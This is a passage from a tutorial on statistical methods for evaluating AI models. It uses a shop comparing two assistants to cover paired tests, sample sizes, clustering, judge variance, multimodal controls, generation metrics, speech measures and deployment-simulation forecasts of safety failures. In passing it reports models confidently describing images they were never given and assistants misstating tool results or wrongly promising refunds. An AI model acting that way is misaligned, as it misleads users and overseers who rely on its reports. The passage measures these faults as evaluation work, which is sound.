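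The statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent on any one question but varied more from one question to the next. The Specialist and the Wobbler differ in the same way, which can't be seen from a plain average. The difficulty estimates were also useful, since they had little to do with the question writers' own difficulty ratings. The shop's staff may be no better at predicting which conversations will be hard for a model.

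With only two models and one run of each item, the shop can use a simpler calculation.

### Comparing A and B item by item

Here are the results for both models on the same 1,000 items:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 770 | 50 | 820 |
| A fails | 70 | 110 | 180 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

B's pass rate is 2.0 percentage points higher. To find the standard error of that gain, score each item as B's result minus A's. The score is +1 on the 70 items that only B passed, −1 on the 50 that only A passed, and 0 on the other 880. The variance of these scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

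120/1,000 − 0.02² = 0.1196

Dividing the variance by the number of items and taking the square root gives a standard error of √(0.1196/1,000) = 0.0109, or 1.09 points. The 95% interval is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.09, or about −0.1 to 4.1 points. It includes zero, so the shop can't yet say that B is better.

An analyst who had only the two totals would have to treat them as results from unrelated samples:

√(0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,000) = 0.0168

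That is 1.68 points, and the interval would run from −1.3 to 5.3. Pairing helps because A and B tend to do poorly on the same conversations. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 28% of items instead of 12%. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it takes no extra testing, but the shop has to keep each item's score, not just the totals.

When the item scores are missing, the ordinary standard error of one model's score is a rough substitute for the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are about the same on many benchmarks. For the shop, that rule would give 1.2 points, close to the correct 1.09.

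### How many items a comparison needs

A test's power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size. Testers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a paired comparison, the number of items required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item differences / gap²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. To detect a gain of two points, the shop needs 7.85 × 0.1196/0.02², or about 2,350 items. With unrelated samples, it would need about 5,500 for each model. Halving the gap means four times as many items.

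With 1,000 items, the shop has only a 45% chance of detecting a true two-point gain. A significant positive result would also exaggerate that gain, because the observed gain must exceed 2.1 points to be significant. The smallest gain the shop can detect with 80% power is 2.8 × 1.09, or about 3.1 points, which is roughly the improvement its plan requires.

The shop has to estimate the variance from a pilot, and the variance depends mostly on how often the two models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tested some changes that altered the verdict on only 2.5% to 7.5% of video questions. For those changes, a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from a change that altered more answers. With 1,000 items, the shop could detect a gain of about 1.8 points if A and B disagreed on 4% of the items instead of 12%.

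Standard calculators make it easy to get the sample size wrong. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compares two models with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results. This comparison needs 1,028 items. Three common tools and formulas return a figure for unpaired samples, and a user who then applies the usual adjustment for correlation gets 515.

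Kotawala also checked whether public rankings had enough questions to support the gaps they displayed. In 11 of 40 comparisons between small open models, and in four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so size alone is no guarantee. The verdict doesn't mean that the models are equal, and some of these gaps may be real. Pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is a paired one.)

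### Showing that B is not worse

If B is cheaper or faster than A, the shop may only need to know that B is no worse. No test can show that two pass rates are exactly equal, so the shop has to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest drop in pass rate it would still count as "not worse". The choice of margin is a business decision. With a margin of one percentage point, B passes if the whole 95% interval for B's pass rate minus A's lies above −1 point.

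The interval from −0.1 to 4.1 meets this standard for showing that B is not worse than A, but it includes zero, so the same 1,000 conversations do not show that B is better. The unpaired interval, which starts at −1.3, would have shown neither.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that B is "not worse". If the shop had tested 100 items and seen the same proportions, the interval would run from −4.8 to 8.8 points. That result isn't significant, but B could still be almost five points worse.

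Ruling out a small loss takes a lot of data. If A and B are equally good and disagree on 12% of items, the shop needs about 9,400 items for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than one point. The guardrail on wrong promises of money allows a rise of only half a point. If the models disagree about money in 2% of conversations, testing that guardrail takes about 6,300 randomly chosen conversations, so the shop oversamples those about refunds.

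### Items that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that each item adds independent information. Suppose instead that the 1,000 conversations came from 200 customers, with five from each. Some customers write clearly and others don't, so two conversations with the same customer are more likely than average to have the same result. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of

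√(1 + (items per customer − 1) × correlation) = √(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.48

The standard error of A's 82% rises from 1.2 points to 1.8, and the 1,000 conversations are only as informative as 455 independent ones. When comparing A and B, the shop should use the correlation between the differences between their scores on each item, which may be lower because a confusing customer is hard for both models.

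For groups of unequal size, Miller gives a formula that needs no separate estimate of the correlation. It subtracts the mean score from each item's score and adds up the differences within each group. It then squares the group totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. A customer whose five conversations all failed adds (5 × 0.82)², or 16.8, to the sum, while five failures from five different customers would add only 3.4. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

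Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly. The test material was a set of school mathematics templates, each of which produces many problems by changing the names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, from many templates or from few, and recorded how much a small model's score varied:

| Templates × problems from each | Typical variation in the score (standard deviation) | How often the ordinary 95% interval was right | The same, after resampling whole templates |
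|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The last column shows results from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, here a whole template at a time. Even these intervals are too narrow with only ten templates, because ten are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from 15 other questions and widening the ordinary interval to match. On the more concentrated samples, the widened interval contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time, but the correction was not enough for pass@16.

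Groups don't always matter so much. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the variation from 7.1 points to 9.0. The shop can avoid most of the problem by sampling one conversation per customer.

Whether something counts as a group depends on the claim. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, the number of unresolved gaps in the top ten rose from four to six. The number of questions needed to separate one pair of models rose from 432 to 13,621, because one model's lead was concentrated in certain subjects. That adjustment is right for a claim about subjects outside the test. But if every future test will have the same mix of subjects, the choice of subjects adds no random error. Qiu found that variation between topics and levels on a mathematics benchmark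 looked like clustering, but no longer added uncertainty once the mix was fixed.

### More attempts or more items

Running each item several times averages out the luck of generation, but not the luck of which items the test contains. With K attempts at each of n items,

variance of the score = (variance between items + variance between attempts/K)/n

so extra attempts reduce only part of the uncertainty. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how large that part is. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs, which left little luck to average out. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. These figures are for one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would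 probably leave more to gain.

Wang reached a more favourable conclusion about repetition, because he studied differences between models instead of single scores. Pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty, so what remains is mostly the luck of generation, and averaging reduces that. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, he estimates how large a gap between two typical models has to be before it is significant:

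| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 2 to 4 points |

Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and at low temperatures the variation between questions can again exceed the variation between attempts at the same question. So the shop should run a small pilot with two or three attempts per item to see how much each source contributes to its own variance.

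Suppose the pilot shows that two-thirds of the variance in the comparison of A and B comes from generation: 0.08 of the 0.12, with 0.04 from the items. Four attempts per item would reduce the total to 0.04 + 0.08/4 = 0.06, and the standard error from 1.09 points to 0.77. Using 2,000 items once each would do the same with half as many runs. New items are therefore the better buy unless they are expensive, as they are when an expert has to write each one and check its answer. Zhou and colleagues work out the best number of attempts for a single model's score:

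K = √((variance between attempts/variance between items) × (cost of an item/cost of an attempt))

On their benchmark, where the first ratio was about 0.28, five runs per problem are best if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run.

The shop should average the scores for each item before calculating the standard error, however many attempts it makes. Counting four attempts at each of 1,000 items as 4,000 independent results repeats the clustering mistake. In the programming study, that mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems.

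Repeating a single task many times can show which coding agent is better at that task, but not which is better at programming. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study in which coding agents repeated one task. Detecting an upgrade to the underlying model took about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart took roughly 39 to 113.

### Correcting for many comparisons

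Testing more models or metrics raises the chance of a false alarm, as the shop found with its 12 metrics. The usual corrections use p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. For A and B, it is about 0.07.

Suppose the shop compares four candidates with A and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Without a correction, three are below 0.05. There are three common ways to adjust:

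- Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and requires every p-value to be below the result, 0.0125. Only one candidate passes.
- Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Two candidates pass. The chance of any false alarm is still at most 5%, so Holm's method is preferable to Bonferroni's.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the candidates that pass, instead of the chance of having any. Three candidates pass, which is reasonable if they are only going on to another round of tests.

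Corrections for multiple comparisons matter most for rankings, which compare every model with every other. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores for nine older models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have shown some of those gaps to be significant.

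The shop needs no correction for its primary metric, because it chose just one in advance. Guardrails don't need one either, because B has to pass all of them, so adding more can't help a bad model get through. Adding more does raise the chance that a good model fails. If B has a 90% chance of passing each of four unrelated tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Checking a live experiment every day and stopping at the first good result is another form of multiple comparison, with its own corrections.

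### Small samples and rare failures

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, find that this works for benchmarks with thousands of items, but usually gives error bars that are far too small when there are fewer than a few hundred. If the assistant passes 19 of 20 items, the usual interval runs from 85% to 105%, which is impossible. Wilson's interval is a better choice. Writing z for 1.96, it is

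(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

and gives a range from 76% to 99%.

Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) used simulations to find methods that work for 15 to 100 items. For pass/fail scores, he recommends the Wilson interval for one model and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two models tested on the same items. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at these sample sizes. For paired pass/fail results, none of the bootstrap methods produced intervals that contained the true difference 95% of the time, even with 100 items.

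Better formulas can't make up for too few tasks, though. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports a comparison of two versions with 60 tasks per benchmark. An exact test looks only at the tasks on which the versions disagree, and calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be if each disagreement were a coin toss. Five out of five in one direction has a two-sided probability of 6%, which is too high to count as significant, so the test needs six out of six, a gap of ten percentage points. A version that truly improved 5% of tasks would have had an 8% chance of being detected, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. Arawjo prefers the "mid-p" form of the test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, so five disagreements in one direction would be enough.

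Rare failures are a small-sample problem even in a large test. Suppose the shop checks 3,000 random conversations and finds none in which the assistant showed one customer another's address. The observed rate is zero, and so is its standard error, but the true rate could easily be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the "rule of three":

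95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 conversations, the limit is 0.1%. The shop has 20,000 conversations a month, so up to 20 customers could still see someone else's address in that time. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 conversations without a failure. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and that the checker catches every failure. Running 300 conversations ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 independent conversations. If a model judge catches only 85% of failures, the limit rises to 0.12%.

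### Error that more items do not remove

All these calculations take the judge and the wording of the instructions as given. With a different judge or a different wording, the pass rate might have been higher or lower, and testing more conversations wouldn't reveal it. Messing calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error". Leaving out some terms, its variance is

item variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/M

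for N items, V wordings of the prompt and M judges. The full formula adds variation between repeated runs and interactions, such as a judge's harshness towards particular items.

Suppose that changing the judge typically moves the shop's pass rate by two points and changing the wording moves it by one. With 1,000 items, one judge and one wording, the standard error is √(1.2² + 2² + 1²), or 2.5 points, about twice the 1.2 that the ordinary formula gives. Using ten times as many items would reduce it only to 2.3. Keeping the 1,000 items but using three judges and three wordings would reduce it to 1.8.

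Messing found that ordinary standard errors in real evaluations of safety and political ideology were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. He also simulated tests of different sizes from 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, each scored by three judges with five wordings. He counted how often an interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all of them. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches per test, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra matches made them narrower without moving them closer to it.

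The safety application used 141 responses from four models. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

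The best way to reduce variance depends on the test. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt wording for under 3%. But Messing had excluded one wording that produced many cut-off replies because it didn't ask for a letter as the answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. He therefore recommends running a small pilot to find out where the variance comes from before spending money on reducing it.

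The method assumes that all the wordings mean the same thing and are interchangeable. It also assumes that the random effects are independent and that errors from different sources add together, with interactions only between pairs of sources. In simulations that broke these assumptions, the bias was at most 9%. The interval also allows for judges that the tester hasn't used, so it is wider than necessary if the tester will always use the same panel. The method measures disagreement rather than accuracy, so three judges that all miss the same fault would still appear very precise.

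The method doesn't model judges that favour particular models, which is its most serious gap for choosing between A and B. The shop can look for this by scoring a few hundred conversations with every combination of three judges and three wordings, and calculating B's lead for each. If the lead varies by more than such a small sample would explain, for example from −1 to 5 points, the standard error of 1.09 is too small, and adding conversations won't fix it.

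## Testing models that handle images, audio and video

So far, the shop's customers have only sent text. Suppose they can now also send photos of damaged goods, and the assistant has to decide whether a photo supports a refund. The methods for text still apply, but the assistant may now reach the right answer without using the photo. For example, if a customer writes that her mug arrived in pieces, the assistant could reasonably guess "damaged" from her message alone.

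### Whether the model uses the picture

The standard control is to remove the image, keep the question and run the test again. If the score barely falls, the test doesn't measure how well the model interprets images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *MIRAGE* with four leading models of the time and six widely used benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without any images. In a separate test, models responded more than 60% of the time by confidently describing images they hadn't been given. At the shop, a failed upload could therefore lead to a refund without any photo of the damage.

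The share of accuracy a model keeps can exaggerate the problem, because it ignores lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with the image and 50% without it has kept 71% of its accuracy, even if the words told it nothing. A fairer measure is

share that depends on the image = (accuracy with image − accuracy without) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, commercial models averaged 72.7% accuracy with the image and 51.5% without it, while guessing would give 25.9%. Removing the image therefore eliminated 45% of their above-chance accuracy, so the models could earn more than half of it from the text alone.

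The tester should remove the image without telling the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in most categories than when they removed the image silently. Telling the model therefore makes a benchmark look sounder than it is.

Asadi and colleagues repair a benchmark by dropping every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two. The new scores are useful only for comparing those models. On microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% after the filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

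Better questions also make it harder for models to answer without seeing the images or videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 tasks about everyday images and videos, such as judging whether a car would fit between two others, and requires free-form answers. People scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, and 6.6% with the images and videos removed.

A stricter control edits the image so that the right answer changes. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of pictures in which the edit changed a familiar count, such as the number of legs on an animal. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only six of the edited ones. The shop could photograph a mug before and after breaking it, attach the same complaint to both photos, and give credit only when the assistant gets both right.

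The same controls work for sound. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, found that eight models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy on three benchmarks when the audio was removed. One question gave away its answer by asking for the source of "the moo sound". The researchers left the audio out entirely instead of using a silent recording, because earlier work had found that silent recordings can disturb a model's answers.

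Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five pieces. The model answered about 96% of the questions that needed audio correctly from at least one piece. Luck inflates that figure, since a model guessing among four options on each of five pieces has a 76% chance of being right at least once. Even so, a good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can follow a long phone call.

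### Picture quality, language and accent

Customers' photos are often dark or blurred, and customers write in different languages. If the shop simply collects photos, these factors may be tangled together, for example because most of its Spanish-speaking customers have older phones. It can separate them by testing every combination on the same items. Here are invented results for 200 photos, each in a sharp and a blurred copy, with the complaint in two languages:

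| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo | 90% | 88% |
| Blurred photo | 84% | 70% |

Blur lowers the score by six points in English and by 18 in Spanish. Testing one change at a time would have shown a loss of six points for blur and two for Spanish, suggesting a score of 82% with both changes. The four versions of each photo form a group, so the shop has 200 independent items, not 800.

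Some test photos should be too poor to judge, so that the right response is to ask for another. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave seven models the option of answering "unknown". Under heavy visual noise, two of the models chose it about 80% of the time and the other five at most 16% of the time. With no image, no model chose it more than 11% of the time.

To test accent, the shop can have people with different accents read the same script over the same phone line. It needs several speakers for each accent, because even with twenty recordings of one Glaswegian, a difference might come from her voice or speaking speed rather than her accent.

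### NIST's tests on unseen images

Even a question that requires the image is a poor test if its answer was in the model's training data. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations with suitable data can give NIST a dataset that others can't access, along with a task. Developers can submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data. NIST publishes each score with a margin of error.

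The programme began with three tasks for vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists one example model, an open one from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better, and the third column, worked out from NIST's formulas, shows what a system could score without looking at the images:

| Task | Test size | Without looking | Example model (95% interval) |
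|---|---|---|---|
| Give the probability that a measurement shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 images | 0.22 or better | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Decide whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of DNA data | 10,000 images | 0.50 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 sets of frames | 1.00 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

On the quantum dot task, scored with NIST's version of mean squared error, the model did worse than a system that always gives each possibility a probability of one third. On the DNA task, where NIST averages the two error rates, the model did worse than a coin toss. Reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44.

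The public safety result looks excellent but is less certain than the interval suggests. NIST counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that events occur in 1% of cases, which gives

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A single false alarm in 3,000 sets would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST applied the published weights, the model therefore raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events, and the interval reflects only the misses. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1% even after 3,000 sets without a false alarm. That rate would add almost 2 to the score and make the model worse than a system that never reports anything.

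The programme covers one model and three tasks, so it doesn't yet help anyone choose between models. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

### Whether a generated picture matches the request

Models that produce pictures need different measures, because a prompt has countless acceptable results. To check fidelity to the request, a tester can split the prompt into yes/no questions. Suppose the shop wants a picture for its website and asks for "a red cup to the left of a white plate with two lemons on it". An image model starts from random noise, and a number called the seed fixes that noise, so a new seed gives a new picture. Here are four pictures from the same prompt:

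| Question | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cup? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the cup red? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a plate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the plate white? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cup to the left of the plate? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Are there exactly two lemons on the plate? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The missing cup in the fourth picture causes three "no" answers, since a cup that isn't there can't be red or on the left. Of the 24 answers, 19 (79%) are yes, but only one picture in four (25%) meets the whole request. The shop should use the 25% figure if it publishes pictures automatically. If an employee picks the best of four, pass@4 matters more, and it is 68% at that success rate.

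When an image model is tested with one seed per prompt, the result depends partly on which seed was used. Running several seeds per prompt shows how much the result varies by chance, but pictures from the same prompt aren't independent, so extra seeds can't replace a variety of prompts. Evaluators comparing two models should give both the same number of seeds and score every picture, including the bad ones.

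*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses this method on 801 difficult prompts, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131. A model judge answers the easy questions, such as whether there are many dice, and an output that fails any of them scores zero. Model judges often miscount, so for the hard questions, software draws a box around each die, and an ordinary program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

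The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code, did so in 40.5%, but its pictures were less attractive. These rates may be too high, because Hu and colleagues exclude pictures in which the software can't reliably locate the objects, and some of the excluded pictures contain the wrong objects or illegible text. Results also depend on the system around the model. GPT-Image-2.5's success rate rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first.

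### The Fréchet distance

Researchers often measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An older recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features. For each set, the software calculates the average of every feature and how the features vary together. If there were only one feature, the distance would be

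(difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

With averages of 10 and 12 and standard deviations of 3 and 2, that is 4 + 1 = 5. For many features, with m for a set's list of averages and C for its table of variances and covariances, the formula becomes

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where the trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

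FID can be zero for two different sets of images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of features that follow a bell curve in one set and are spread evenly over a range in the other. If their averages and covariances match, FID is still zero. FID also doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so shuffling a model's images among its prompts would leave the score unchanged.

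FID can also disagree with people because of the features it uses. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) explains that training a network to recognise objects teaches it to disregard texture and sharpness, which people notice, since a blurred dog is still a dog. Small technical choices can matter too. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) cites cases in which resizing or compressing images made them worse but improved their FID.

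*One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025) used both FID and human judgement to compare a large image model with a faster one trained to imitate it. The models' FID scores differed, but people favoured the faster model's pictures as more realistic by only 55% to 45%. FID is still an easy way to notice that a new version of a model has changed a lot, but the shop can't use it to decide whether a given picture is fit to publish.

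### Side-by-side preferences

To find out which pictures people prefer, the shop can run the same blind side-by-side comparisons as for text. Both pictures should come from the same prompt and be the same size, and raters should be able to answer "about the same".

Suppose raters compare pictures for 200 prompts. They prefer B's in 90 cases and A's in 70, and the other 40 are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, B's win rate is (90 + 20)/200, or 55%. The usual calculation gives a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval from 49% to 61%. That interval includes 50%, so the shop can't yet say that people prefer B's pictures.

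When a prompt asks for two lemons, raters may prefer an attractive picture of three to a dull picture of two. They should therefore say separately which picture they like better and which follows the request.

### How far model judges agree with people

Model judges are cheaper than human raters, and they do well on plain questions about content. Hu and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 94.7% of the easy questions. Judging edits is harder. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged about 87% of edited pictures correctly, and GPT 5.1 about 77%. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 out of 1 at judging whether an edit followed the instructions, but only 0.45 at judging visual quality.

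Results for text inside pictures conflict. Gemini 3 Pro did best of all on translated text in *GEditBench v2*, at 97%. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) compared a Gemini judge's scores with people's over 500 pictures. The rank correlation was 0.87, but agreement was weaker where lettering and layout mattered. A judge may be able to choose the better of two translations and still miss a misspelt word.

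Model judges also seem to call ties less often than people do. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three model judges which of two images showed a value more strongly. A majority of people answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, but a majority of judges did so for only five. When people chose an image, the judges chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The judges agreed with one another more than people did (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.30), but that agreement did not show that they were right.

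For video, *RoboJudge* (2026) measures a model judge's agreement with people by correlation, exact matches and squared error. The choice of measure matters because a judge that rates every clip one point higher than people do has a perfect correlation but no exact matches. *Omni-Judge* (2026) notes that existing model judges deal almost exclusively with silent video, although newer generators also produce sound. A judge that doesn't process sound can't detect when a voice is out of sync with the lips.

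### Speech

If the shop puts its assistant on the phone, it has to check what the assistant hears. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

Suppose a customer says "please cancel order four one seven and refund my card", and the system hears "please cancel order four one eleven and refund card". Of the ten words spoken, one is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 20%. The missing "my" is harmless, but the wrong number could get someone else's order cancelled. The shop should therefore also count how often the system gets the whole order number right, and report both figures for each accent.

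The shop can use the same formula to test the assistant's own voice. A speech recogniser transcribes what the assistant said, and the shop compares the transcript with the intended text. Some of the errors will come from the recogniser, so a person should listen to a sample.

Response delay is the time from the end of the customer's speech to the first sound of the reply, measured at the customer's end of the line. The shop should report the median and the 95th percentile, because an average can obscure the long waits that people remember. If 90 replies take 0.6 seconds and ten take 5 seconds, the average is about 1 second, a delay no customer experienced, while the median is 0.6 seconds and the 95th percentile is 5 seconds.

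Interruptions need two rates:

- cutting in = customer's pauses during which the assistant starts talking / all pauses in mid-sentence
- failing to yield = interruptions after which the assistant keeps talking / all interruptions by the customer

Test calls should include a caller who pauses for two seconds to find an order number and one who murmurs "uh-huh" without wanting the assistant to stop. An assistant that replies after half a second of silence feels quick, but it will talk over anyone who pauses for longer. If the shop compared A and B on delay alone, it might choose the one that interrupts more.

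## Estimating a new model's failure rates from past conversations

Before the shop switches to B, its managers will want to know how often customers would encounter each fault in an ordinary month. The final test set gives a rough estimate for common faults. For rarer ones, OpenAI has developed deployment simulation, which replays a very large number of past conversations. OpenAI has also published a comparison of the method's forecasts with what happened after release.

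### Why difficult prompts don't predict rates

Developers often test a model on prompts that earlier models handled badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.4's failure rates on such prompts and in ChatGPT. On the difficult prompts, the model produced banned violent content 16.9% of the time and banned sexual content 6.7%. In ChatGPT, banned sexual content was eight times as common as banned violent content, at 110.2 replies per 100,000 compared with 13.7 for violent content.

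Both sets of figures can be right because, as with the oversampled refunds, the rate in real use also depends on how common each kind of request is, which a test of difficult prompts doesn't measure. Even a perfect score on such a test is not very reassuring. Four GPT-5 models in a row had a failure rate of 0.0% on difficult prompts about extremism, but their rates in ChatGPT ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

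### How a replay works

Deployment simulation takes its requests from real use, so common requests are common in the test too. For the shop, it would have seven steps:

1. Draw customer messages at random from recent conversations with A.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
3. Let B write the next reply, with the instructions and tools it would have in real use.
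4. Search B's replies for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet, and add any important ones to the list.
5. Freeze the graders, which means fixing the instructions that the model judge will use for each fault.
6. Calculate how often each fault occurs in B's replies, and record these rates as the forecast.
7. If B goes live, run the same graders on its real conversations and publish how far off the forecast was.

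Suppose the shop's 20,000 conversations last month contained 80,000 customer messages, and the shop replays 20,000 of those messages. B wrongly promises money in 100 replies, or 0.5%. Conversations average four replies, so B would make an average of 0.02 wrong promises per conversation, and at most 2% of conversations would contain one. The share would be lower if some conversations contained several. The 95% interval for the 2% figure is 1.6% to 2.4%, which is within the shop's limit of 2.5%.

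Each replay tests only one of B's replies. The earlier replies are A's, so if A has already promised a refund, B has to deal with that promise. The replay also can't show how the customer would have answered B. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Judges built on GPT-5 checked the conversations for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven involved banned or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine included misstating what a tool had returned.

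The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts they analysed without knowing the outcomes, but not entirely before release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Among banned-content faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

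The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases that the simulation predicted correctly and the difficult prompts predicted incorrectly. There were no cases of the reverse, but the difference still falls just short of statistical significance on an exact test. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would have been correct in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

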